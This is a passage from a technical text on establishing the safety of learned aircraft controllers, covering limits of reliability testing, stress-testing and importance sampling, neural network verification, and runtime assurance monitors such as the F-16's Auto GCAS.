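In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to directly test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies until one failed would take 114 years. Either test would produce only one failure, which is too few for a reliable estimate. Their argument concerned ordinary software, but it also applies to a frozen policy, because the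 function stays the same and chance enters through the inputs it receives.

Fixing each fault found in testing and extrapolating the trend would still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this with records from six programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs were removed, but the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. For the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

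Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, its total running time was 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio was 70.

They also put the problem in Bayesian terms, in which an engineer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. For an engineer who starts with no opinion, the probability that a system survives another $t$ hours after $t_0$ faultless ones is

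$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half. An engineer who wants even odds that the system will run for another billion hours without failure must therefore have already seen it do so for a billion hours.

### Prior evidence, similar systems and redundancy

Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it, such as how it was designed, and Bayesian statistics lets them count that knowledge. But they would need a great deal of it to support a claim that goes far beyond the length of the test. Littlewood and Strigini show that to claim, after a thousand-hour test, that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours, an engineer essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins. The test then adds almost nothing, and the claim depends on whatever justified the earlier belief.

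Past success with similar systems might justify the claim that a new system meets its failure-rate target. Suppose a development method has produced $n$ systems and all of them met their targets. If we start with no opinion about how often the method succeeds, the probability that the next system will meet its target is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, there is still about an 8 per cent chance that the eleventh system will miss its target. The calculation also assumes that the new system is similar enough to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no measure of similarity that would settle whether it is. Similarity is even harder to judge for learned policies, because two racing policies can share a network design, a simulator and a training algorithm, yet one can crash on a track that the other flies perfectly.

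Having separately written programs vote can lower the failure rate, but the gain is smaller if they tend to fail on the same inputs. If three programs are each wrong once in a million runs and their errors are independent, two will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input far more often than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody.

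Testing is unlikely to reveal dependence between versions' failures in a reliable system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million. A century of testing would probably include no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Networks trained in the same simulator have an even more obvious reason to fail together. Three policies trained without gusts above 8 metres per second will all be in unfamiliar conditions when a gust reaches 12.

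Each of these replies strengthens the claim that testing can support, but by much less than the several orders of magnitude at issue. Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged their original message still valid, but objected to readers who had taken it as a fixed numerical limit. How much an engineer can claim depends on the system and the evidence available for it. They also argued that good development practice is evidence that a program has no faults, rather than evidence for a particular low failure rate. That argument may help with a short program, but it helps much less with a learned policy that already fails in some of its simulated runs.

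### Retraining restarts the count

A frozen policy is defined by its weights, so changing the weights creates a new system. The old policy's flight hours count towards the new policy's record only if someone can argue that the relevant behaviour carried over.

Ordinary software has the same problem in a milder form. Littlewood and Strigini note that the harm a bad fix can do has no upper limit, and that the only apparent way to regain confidence is to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Retraining is harder to check because it can change every weight in the network, whereas a programmer fixing a bug usually changes a few lines, and a colleague can trace what depends on them. When Green and colleagues retrained a racing policy on a new track, its success on the earlier tracks fell to zero.

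The cost is easy to work out. Suppose a team flies 300 test points without a failure:

| Retraining | Faultless test points per version | Upper bound on the final version's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 300 | 1% |
| After every 100 | 100 | 3% |
| After every 10 | 10 | 26% |
| After each one | 1 | 95% |

(The last two figures come from the exact formula, because the rule of three is inaccurate for short runs.) Rapid updating of the kind practised on the X-62A improves an agent quickly but leaves very little evidence about the final version. A team can retrain quickly during development, then freeze the policy before starting the tests that count toward its failure-rate claim.

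Regression tests, which run the new version on scenarios that the old one passed, recover part of the loss. If the new version passes all 3,000 scenarios in a random sample, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on its failure rate in such scenarios. In simulation this takes only computer time. Engineers can also feed recorded flight data to both versions and compare their commands, although small differences can build up in flight.

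The bound covers only the kinds of scenario in the collection. It no longer holds if the team keeps retraining until the new version passes, because the scenarios have then become training material. Many regression tests also check more basic properties than safety. *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026) describes regression tests for a learned supervisor that adjusts the commands given to a fixed-wing drone's autopilot. They check, for example, that the simulated aircraft and wind behave identically from run to run and that the software rejects invalid settings. They don't cover higher-fidelity aerodynamics, tests on the real hardware or flight tests.

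### Importance sampling

Even in simulation, measuring a rare failure rate by random testing takes many runs. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a learned controller for a four-legged robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. Random testing needs about 2,800 runs to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce a hundred, which is roughly enough to estimate the rate to within 10 per cent. Estimating a rate of one in a billion with the same precision would take a hundred billion runs.

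*Importance sampling* is the oversampling and reweighting that FIRE, described earlier, uses in training, applied here to measuring a finished policy. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, give the estimate as

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[\tau_i \text{ is a failure}]$$

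Here $\tau_i$ is one simulated flight, $p$ is its probability in real operation, $q$ is its probability in the altered simulator, and the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a motor fault occurs on one flight in 100,000 and is the only cause of crashes. Engineers make it occur in half of 10,000 simulated flights, and 1,000 of those flights end in a crash. Each crash gets a weight of 0.00001 divided by 0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated crash rate is therefore 1,000 × 0.00002 / 10,000, or two crashes per million flights. Random sampling would have needed half a million flights to produce one crash on average.

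Choosing $q$ is hard when nobody knows which conditions are dangerous. A flight of several hundred steps has a disturbance at every step, and most combinations of disturbances are harmless. Delecki and colleagues train a network to choose each disturbance from the system's current state. On a simulated pendulum balancing upright, the network learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning. Its disturbances caused falls on both sides, while 200 randomly sampled runs produced none.

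The estimate can be wrong without any visible sign. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, warn that the method can miss the less likely kinds of failure and so give a biased estimate. If the network had found only the falls to the left, and falls to both sides were equally common, the estimate would have been half the true rate. More runs with the same network would have made the wrong estimate look more precise.

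### Adaptive stress testing and ACAS X

An engineer who wants to repair a system may care less about its failure rate than about how it is most likely to fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for the most probable path to a failure. They train a reinforcement learning agent to act as the environment. It chooses a disturbance $x$ in each state $s$, and it receives the reward

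$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{at the end, if the system failed} \\ -d & \text{at the end, if it did not} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

The bonus $R_E$ makes reaching a failure the agent's main objective. The miss distance $d$ measures how close an unsuccessful attempt came to failure. Summing the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among paths that end in failure, the most likely one earns the highest reward. Without the logarithm term, the agent would find many absurd failures, such as a pilot diving at another aircraft at the last moment.

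Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew before they received an instruction. A failure was a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random sampling of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

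Many of the collisions combined several unlucky events. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so the pilot began climbing towards the other aircraft from below. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received the same instruction and closed in on each other at matching climb rates. The developers already knew of this weakness and were working on it.

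The 18 per cent is the share of searches that succeeded, so it doesn't measure how often ACAS X fails. In nearly six million encounters sampled at random from the same traffic model, a later prototype had a near collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety. Delecki and colleagues add that such searches tend to converge on one failure and leave others unexplored.

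A version of the method that compares two systems could be useful after retraining, to test the new weights against the old. It runs both systems in parallel and rewards the search agent when the new one fails and the old one doesn't. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, in 2,700 encounters, keeping the ten best paths from each. They found 28 paths, from 10 encounters, on which only ACAS X had a near collision. With the roles reversed, they found 39 paths, from 22 encounters, on which only TCAS did. ACAS X was safer overall but worse in a few situations, which an average would have hidden.

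For a military opponent, the likelihood term has to be removed, since an enemy won't avoid a manoeuvre just because ordinary pilots rarely fly it. The test then becomes the search described earlier for an opponent that exploits the agent, restricted to manoeuvres that a real aircraft can fly.

### Stress tests of learned controllers

Recent work applies related searches to learned flight controllers, mostly without estimating a failure rate. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) tests a learned path-following controller against an adversary that chooses errors in the aircraft's aerodynamics. In 1,000 trials per configuration, the learned controller tracked its path better than a conventional one under both adversarial and random errors. But it had trained against adversarial errors, so the test doesn't show how it would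 cope with an unfamiliar kind of attack.

*A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) takes a simpler approach, raising the wind or the payload step by step until the controller fails. This finds the limit of safe performance for one condition at a time, so it can miss dangerous combinations of conditions like the one that destroyed the X-15.

*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) presents a method that uses fewer full simulations to search for obstacle layouts that endanger an autonomous drone. A fast learned model predicts how closely the drone will pass the obstacles, and the full simulator runs only the promising cases. The method ranked first in a drone-testing competition in 2024 and 2025 and second in 2026. However, its varied test cases did not consistently produce varied flight paths, so many different-looking tests may expose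 the same weakness.

### What the simulator contributes to the estimate

All these methods measure failure in a simulated world, and the simulation lemma has already shown how small errors at each step can add up over a flight. Bianco, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation*, measured the effect on one policy, which flies a drone through a narrow swinging frame:

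| Setting | Trials | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| More detailed simulator | 100 | 19% |
| Real drone | 10 | 20% |

With only ten real flights, the 95 per cent interval for the real failure rate runs from 6 to 51 per cent. Even its lower end is about eight times the 0.7 per cent failure rate in the training simulator. Importance sampling in that simulator would only have made the 0.7 per cent estimate more precise.

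The probabilities assigned to the disturbances matter as much as the physics. Delecki and colleagues note that these usually come from recorded data or expert judgement. In the motor example, if the fault occurs on one flight in 10,000 instead of the assumed one in 100,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. Lee and colleagues found an error in the other direction. Their simulator left out the early warnings that ACAS X gives pilots about nearby traffic, so it made some sudden manoeuvres look more likely than they are.

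When the claimed failure rate is very low, the hazards a simulator omits can matter more than all those it includes. Suppose a simulation puts a policy's crash rate at one in a billion hours, but the simulator leaves out a kind of icing that brings the aircraft down once in a million hours. The real rate is then about one in a million, a thousand times the estimate. A team would again need to fly three billion hours without a failure to rule out every such omission. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 2011, that cheap computing allows enormous amounts of simulated testing, but it is then uncertain whether the test set-up can be trusted.

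A specific failure is easier to check than a failure rate. After a search finds a failure, engineers can rerun it in a better simulator, or fly a milder version at a safe height and see whether the aircraft starts to respond as predicted. Finding failures that the simulator cannot produce requires a search that includes the real system. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) does this for robots by using results from a stand-in that is easier to test to choose trials on the target system. It found tasks in which only the target failed.

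## Mathematical proof and runtime protection

A proof can cover every situation within stated limits, whereas a test shows only what a controller does in one. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) point out in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that simulations evaluate only a finite number of encounters, so they can't guarantee that a network responds correctly in all possible ones. A proof also needs no estimate of how often each situation occurs. If it covers all gusts up to 12 metres per second, it holds even for rare gusts and those an opponent produces deliberately.

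Current tools can produce mathematical proofs only for small controllers and short flights. Engineers therefore also use *runtime assurance*, in which a simple monitor watches the learned policy and hands control to a trusted backup before the aircraft reaches a stated limit. The proof must then cover the monitor and the backup instead of the policy.

### Interval bounds through three neurons

Suppose a tiny network adjusts the thrust of the altitude-holding drone. Its only input, $x$, is the drone's distance below its target height in metres. Two hidden neurons feed one output neuron, whose value $y$ is the extra thrust in newtons:

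$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x-1) \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$ is a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Engineers want to prove that the network never adds more than 2 newtons when the drone is from 1 metre too high ($x=-1$) to 3 metres too low ($x=3$).

Interval arithmetic sends the whole range through the network at once. Since $x$ runs from −1 to 3, $h_1$ runs from 0 to 3. Since $x-1$ runs from −2 to 2, $h_2$ runs from 0 to 2. The output is therefore at least 0 − 2 = −2 and at most 3 − 0 = 3.

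These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the 2-newton limit. The upper one combines $h_1=3$, which requires the drone to be 3 metres low, with $h_2=0$, which requires it to be at most 1 metre low. Splitting the range into pieces removes most of these impossible combinations:

| Range of $x$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Bounds on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
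| 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

No piece allows more than 2 newtons, which proves the limit for every height in the range.

The network's true maximum is 1 newton. Proving a limit of 1.1 newtons this way would require dividing the range from $x=1$ to $x=3$ into 20 pieces, each 0.1 metres wide. This is easy with one input, but 12 inputs, each cut into 20 pieces, would produce about four million billion boxes to check. Modern tools reduce this number by carrying linear functions of the input through the network instead of plain numbers, so the $x$ in $h_1$ and the $x$ in $h_2$ can partly cancel.

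### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

An exact method uses the fact that each ReLU is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input unchanged. Once every neuron's setting is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find its largest output. But a network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of settings, or about $2\times10^{90}$. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle to exact verification.

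*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that avoids most of the combinations. It extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programming, and looks for a violation of the requirement. On the three-neuron network, it could work like this:

1. The solver treats each ReLU's output as a free variable and looks for any solution with $y$ above 2. It might propose $x=0$, $h_1=3$ and $h_2=0$.
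2. This breaks the first neuron's rule, since $\max(0,0)$ is 0. The solver repairs it by changing $x$ to 3. Now the second neuron is wrong, because its output should be 2, and correcting that lowers $y$ to 1.
3. When repairs keep failing, the solver splits on one neuron. If the second neuron is off, $x$ is at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1. If it is on, $h_1=x$ and $h_2=x-1$, so $y$ is exactly 1. Neither case allows a violation.

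The solver never had to split on the first neuron, so it examined two cases instead of four. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many problems need few splits or none, which is why the method is practical. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as sound and complete, meaning its answers are correct and it can always settle the question given enough time. Adaptive stress testing, by contrast, can find a failure but can't prove that none exists.

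Reluplex was tested mainly on a prototype of ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. ACAS X stores its advice in a very large table, and *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that a neural network can replace the table using a thousandth of the storage, with comparable performance in simulation. Reluplex proved safety properties of networks ten times as large as those earlier methods could handle.

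Exact verification is also good at finding errors. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out where each piece of advice is safe to give, then used Reluplex to check networks trained on an illustrative collision-avoidance table. They found thousands of situations where the networks gave unsafe advice.

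*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) examines a simple repair for networks that replace a lookup table. Engineers compare the network with the table at every stored input, list the inputs where the network is wrong, and make the aircraft use the list instead of the network in those cases. A less accurate network needs a longer list. This can't be done for a policy trained on rewards, because no table gives the right command for every state.

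*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) still included ACAS Xu as a benchmark, now alongside image-recognition networks. Verifying a network by itself has become much easier since 2017, but a flight controller's outputs also affect the inputs it receives next.

### Following the network and the aircraft together

A network can give an acceptable command at every instant and still fly into the ground over several seconds. *Closed-loop reachability* checks for this by following every possible flight at once:

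1. Start with a box that contains all the permitted starting states, such as every height from 49 to 51 metres.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give anywhere in the box.
3. Use the equations of motion to find a new box that contains every state the aircraft could be in one time step later.
4. Check that the new box contains no unsafe state, then repeat from there.

Each box contains every reachable state, but usually some unreachable ones too. If a box overlaps the unsafe region, the overlap may consist only of unreachable states, so the result is inconclusive.

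The range of unreachable states can grow quickly. Suppose a controller halves the drone's height error at each step, so that an error of $d$ becomes $d-0.5d$. If the error starts between −1 and 1 metre, it is at most 1 millimetre after ten steps. A crude tool that bounds the error and the correction separately would combine an error of 1 metre with a half-metre correction in the wrong direction. Its box would grow by half at every step and allow errors of up to 58 metres after ten.

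Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce this growth by following the links between states and commands across time steps, and by splitting boxes where the bounds are loosest. They compared their tool, CLIPPER, with five others on 12 standard problems. These six show the range of difficulty:

| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Time covered | Best result |
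|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating actuator | 4 | 300 | 20 s | Proved in 0.7 s |
| Simple car | 4 | 500 | 10 s | Proved in 13 s |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 192 | 3 s | Proved in 2.4 s |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 220 | 2 s | States bounded, but the requirement is false |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 5 s | No tool succeeded |
| Docking spacecraft | 4 | 512 | 40 s | No tool succeeded |

Eight of the 12 problems had a true requirement, and CLIPPER proved six of these. For the other four problems, it computed bounds on the states that the system could reach. The next best tool, CORA, handled eight of the 12. Network size alone doesn't determine a problem's difficulty. The quadrotor has a smaller network than the car but three times as many state variables.

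The network in the unsolved quadrotor problem has three layers of 64 neurons, as does the one that flew MonoRace to victory in Abu Dhabi. But the benchmark covers only 50 decisions in five seconds, while MonoRace made about 8,500 in a 17-second race. No tool in the comparison is close to proving such a race safe, even with a perfect model of the drone.

According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the NNV tool can construct the complete set of inputs for which a network violates a requirement. Engineers could use that set to choose the conditions for the next round of training.

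### The modelled aircraft and the stated requirement

A proof applies only to the equations given to the tool. In the aeroplane benchmark, the mass, the three main moments of inertia and the strength of gravity all equal 1. The quadrotor benchmark has no wind, and the comparison divides time into tenth-of-a-second steps for both aircraft. These simplifications are fine for comparing tools, but a proof about this aeroplane would not apply to any real aircraft.

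Engineers can widen the model to include uncertainty. Julian and Kochenderfer bounded how the two aircraft in an encounter could move and then computed every way the encounter could end. When they allowed a wider range of motion, they found potentially unsafe encounters. They could restore the guarantee by adjusting the network's decisions, for example by making it issue alerts more readily. Allowing for a wider range of gusts or opponent's turns would likewise make the proof more useful but harder to obtain.

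A drone can also meet the requirement without flying safely. In Akinwande and colleagues' version of the quadrotor problem, the drone only has to be between 0.94 and 1.06 metres high at some point within five seconds, so it could tumble upwards through that band and then crash.

Another gap is that the mathematics uses exact numbers, while the aircraft's computer rounds them. Tiny differences of this kind reversed the results of some of the simulated dogfights described earlier. The proofs also assume that the network receives the aircraft's true state, but many of the drone crashes described earlier began with an incorrect state estimate.

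### A monitor and a trusted backup

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes runtime assurance as a filter between the main controller and the aircraft. It has four parts:

- The *learned policy* flies the aircraft in normal conditions.
- The *trusted backup* is a simple controller with one job, such as levelling the wings and pulling up.
- The *monitor* repeatedly calculates whether the backup could still keep the aircraft safe if it took over now.
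- The *switching rule* states when the backup takes control and when it gives control back.

The monitor only has to ensure that a safe recovery remains possible, not evaluate whether the policy's command is a good one. The original version, the Simplex architecture, switches completely from the main controller to a backup. Newer versions change the policy's command gradually, and only as much as safety requires.

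Avoiding the ground is the simplest case. Suppose an aircraft is flying at 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, so that it loses 100 metres of height per second. The backup pulls up with a net acceleration of 4 g across the flight path. (A pilot would feel about 5 g, because the wings also have to support the aircraft's weight.) The path is then part of a circle with a radius of $v^2/a$, which is $200^2/(4\times9.81)$, or about 1,019 metres. Levelling out from 30 degrees costs $1{,}019\times(1-\cos30°)$, or 137 metres of height. If one second passes before the pull-up takes effect, the aircraft loses another 100 metres. In general, the height needed is

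$$H = v\,t\sin\theta + \frac{v^2}{a}(1-\cos\theta)$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay, $\theta$ the dive angle and $a$ the net acceleration. Here it comes to 237 metres, so the monitor has to act above roughly 240. That figure depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Situation | Height needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 237 m |
| Pull-up reaches only 3 g | 282 m |
| Delay of two seconds | 337 m |
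| Speed of 300 m/s | 457 m |
| Dive of 60 degrees | 683 m |

A good monitor measures the speed and dive angle and continually recalculates the height at which it must act, but it usually has to assume the delay and the available acceleration. If damage or ice limits the pull-up to 3 g, an aircraft whose monitor acts at 240 metres will hit the ground even though the software has worked as designed.

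### Twelve years of ground avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the learned policy. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the F-16's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

DefenceTalk reports that US Air Force F-16s had 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which a controllable aircraft flew into the ground, killing 24 people. One cause is that hard turns can make a pilot black out. According to research cited in Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, the resulting incapacitation lasts 28 seconds. In the example above, the aircraft would descend 2,800 metres in that time.

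Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, says the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate below about 0.18 per cent per pull-up in similar conditions.

By July 2020 the system had saved 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, according to AFRL. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) gives the latest count, from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, as at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In one case described by Fighter Sweep, an aviation site, the system began to pull a student pilot's aircraft out of a dive at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. A pull-up at that speed needs nearly three times as much height as the same pull-up at 200 metres per second (about 390 knots).

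This list of saves is the best evidence that automatic takeover works in service, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent and the number of unnecessary pull-ups. AFRL's Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot, said that the system had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the F-16 versions that carry it, which suggests that failures have been rare.

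Israel will also fit the system to its F-16s, and Aviation Week reports a similar plan for two types of US Navy jet. In Taiwan, where the system is still in testing, an F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026. The defence ministry then asked the US Air Force to speed up the work, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

### Blending the two controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A, the modified F-16 that has flown learned agents in dogfights, has also tested a newer kind of monitor. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

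$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}} \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}$$

Here $h$ is the smallest safety margin that would remain if the backup took over now, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the system intervenes. With $\beta$ at 0.01 per metre, the backup has less than 1 per cent of the control at a margin of 500 metres, 37 per cent at 100 metres and all of it at zero. Singletary and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the modelled aircraft within its limits whatever the pilot does.

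In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested their runtime protection system in five flights with 14 test points. A human pilot tried to break limits on height, position and g-force. The altitude floor was set at 18,700 feet, so a failure would have harmed no one. The aircraft stayed within its height and position limits but exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g. The proof had assumed that the aircraft responds to commands more simply than it does. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, which is reasonable for overshoots this small, but the overshoots show that even a proved limit needs a margin.

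The tests showed two other shortcomings. The system began to intervene quite far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down while the pilot kept pushing against the limit. A stronger intervention would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

### The standard for runtime assurance

The standards organisation ASTM's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for a function that is too complex to assure, or that its developers did not build to aerospace standards. A learned policy fits both descriptions. The standard covers the architecture, how to choose the safe boundaries, and how to check that the monitors cover them. ASTM states in the scope that the monitor and backup must still meet the development assurance level that a safety assessment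 assigns to them. The strict requirements therefore apply to the monitor and backup instead of the policy.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes an architecture that aims to keep a learned component from compromising safety, even though the component may still behave unexpectedly. How much credit a regulator gives for such an architecture is a separate certification question.

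### A learned policy with a sliding-mode controller

Some designs have a trusted controller correct the policy's commands instead of replacing them. Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, do this for a simulated F-18 recovering from a spin. A learned policy moves the elevator, ailerons and rudder. A *sliding-mode controller* combines the error in each angle, its rate of change and its accumulated past into one number, $s$, and pushes hard against any departure of $s$ from zero. The total command is

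$$u = u_{\text{policy}} + \zeta\, u_{\text{sliding}}$$

The factor $\zeta$ is 1 when an angle is more than about 3 degrees from its target. It returns to 0 when the error falls below a smaller threshold, and the gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching. In simulation, the combined controller recovered almost as fast as the policy alone and moved the control surfaces much more smoothly. The sliding-mode controller alone took 8 to 10 seconds longer.

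Sayyed and Sinha prove that $s$ shrinks towards zero if

$$\zeta\epsilon > \bar\delta + \bar d$$

where $\epsilon$ is the minimum strength of the correction, $\bar\delta$ is the largest error the policy can introduce and $\bar d$ is the largest outside disturbance. The proof assumes these two limits and does not derive them for a real aircraft. The equation it starts from also places no limit on the combined command, although real control surfaces can move only so far. And when $\zeta$ is 0, the left side is 0, so the condition fails if there is any error or disturbance at all. The theorem therefore covers the aircraft only while the sliding-mode controller is switched on.

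Sayyed and Sinha also ran 1,000 simulated trials with random starting speeds, angles and rotation rates. The final angle of attack was mostly within half a degree of its target. This is encouraging but is not a proof, and they call the trials an empirical check, not a reachability analysis. The trials varied six quantities, and an even grid of 1,000 points would include only about three values of each, so a small region of failure could easily lie between the points. Even if all 1,000 trials succeeded, by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent for starting conditions drawn in the same way. The trials also did not vary the aircraft's aerodynamics or the disturbances, and they used a policy from a single training run.

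### How much protection a monitor gives

The most serious objection to runtime assurance is that a monitor guards only against the hazards its designers chose. In some of the X-62A tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly and the system did not limit the loss. Auto GCAS does not prevent mid-air collisions, which AFRL says account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a plan for a neural network to fly an aircraft in formation. The monitor keeps the aircraft away from its leader and inside its airspace, but a human pilot has to take over if any other aircraft comes close.

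A monitor needs to list only the bad outcomes, without listing everything that could cause them. Outcomes such as hitting the ground, hitting another aircraft or losing too much speed are far fewer than the conditions that could lead to them. Auto GCAS pulls up whether the pilot has blacked out, become disoriented or stopped paying attention, and it could do the same for a policy that dives because of an unfamiliar gust. This is a strong argument for monitoring, but the backup must also work from whatever state the policy leaves the aircraft in. Singletary and colleagues' backup turn assumes an upright aircraft, and a failing policy could leave it upside down.

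Monitors can also interrupt good flying. A fighter may need to dive low, and an early pull-up could spoil an attack or an escape. Altunkaya and Özkol report a consensus that an intervention should be "timely and aggressive", which means waiting until the last moment and then using the largest permitted command. It must also "do no harm", so it can't overstress the aircraft or pilot, make the aircraft uncontrollable, or stop the pilot from intervening. Designers would have to rethink the last rule for a learned policy, because the monitor has to be able to overrule the policy. Waiting until the last moment also leaves less room for error. In simulation, Altunkaya and Özkol's own design, which uses a formal safety method, avoided the ground in 849 of 850 random dives.

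If the monitor and the policy share their sensors, one false reading can make both fail. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and its terrain map. In the simulated attacks on delivery drones, the largest position error was 60 metres. If false signals raised the measured height by that much, an aircraft that needed 237 metres to recover might start its pull-up at about 180. Engineers can add 60 metres to the threshold, which would cause more unnecessary pull-ups, or give the monitor a separate sensor, such as a radar that measures height directly. A monitor can also cause harm itself, as when a safety circuit shut off the X-15's yaw damping during Michael Adams's spin.

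Even so, a monitor makes the required evidence much easier to collect. Suppose a policy dives dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitor fails in at most 0.18 per cent of pull-ups, the upper bound that the F-16 tests support. If the failures are independent, the aircraft hits the ground at most about twice in a million hours. That rate is still nearly 2,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure in a large civil aircraft, but more than 500 times lower than the rate for the policy alone. Engineers can also retrain the policy without changing the monitor, and the monitor's test record remains valid as long as the new policy doesn't create situations that the record doesn't cover.

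The monitor is also ordinary software, so engineers can verify its code, and AI models that write machine-checkable proofs could speed up that work. Such proofs could show that a monitor always computes the required height correctly and always hands over in time, but not that the aircraft can pull 4 g. They would also reveal little about the learned policy, because its behaviour comes from its weights, and proving that the software multiplies those weights correctly does not limit what the policy commands.

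None of this makes the policy better at fighting or escaping an opponent. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that such filters mostly protect the vehicle and don't check whether it can still complete its mission. For example, an aircraft can stay above its minimum height throughout a fight and still lose. The monitor may even help the opponent, because a wings-level pull-up at a known height is easy to predict. An opponent who knows the switching rule could force the aircraft down and attack during the pull-up. Developers can look for this weakness by training an opponent against the policy and the monitor together.

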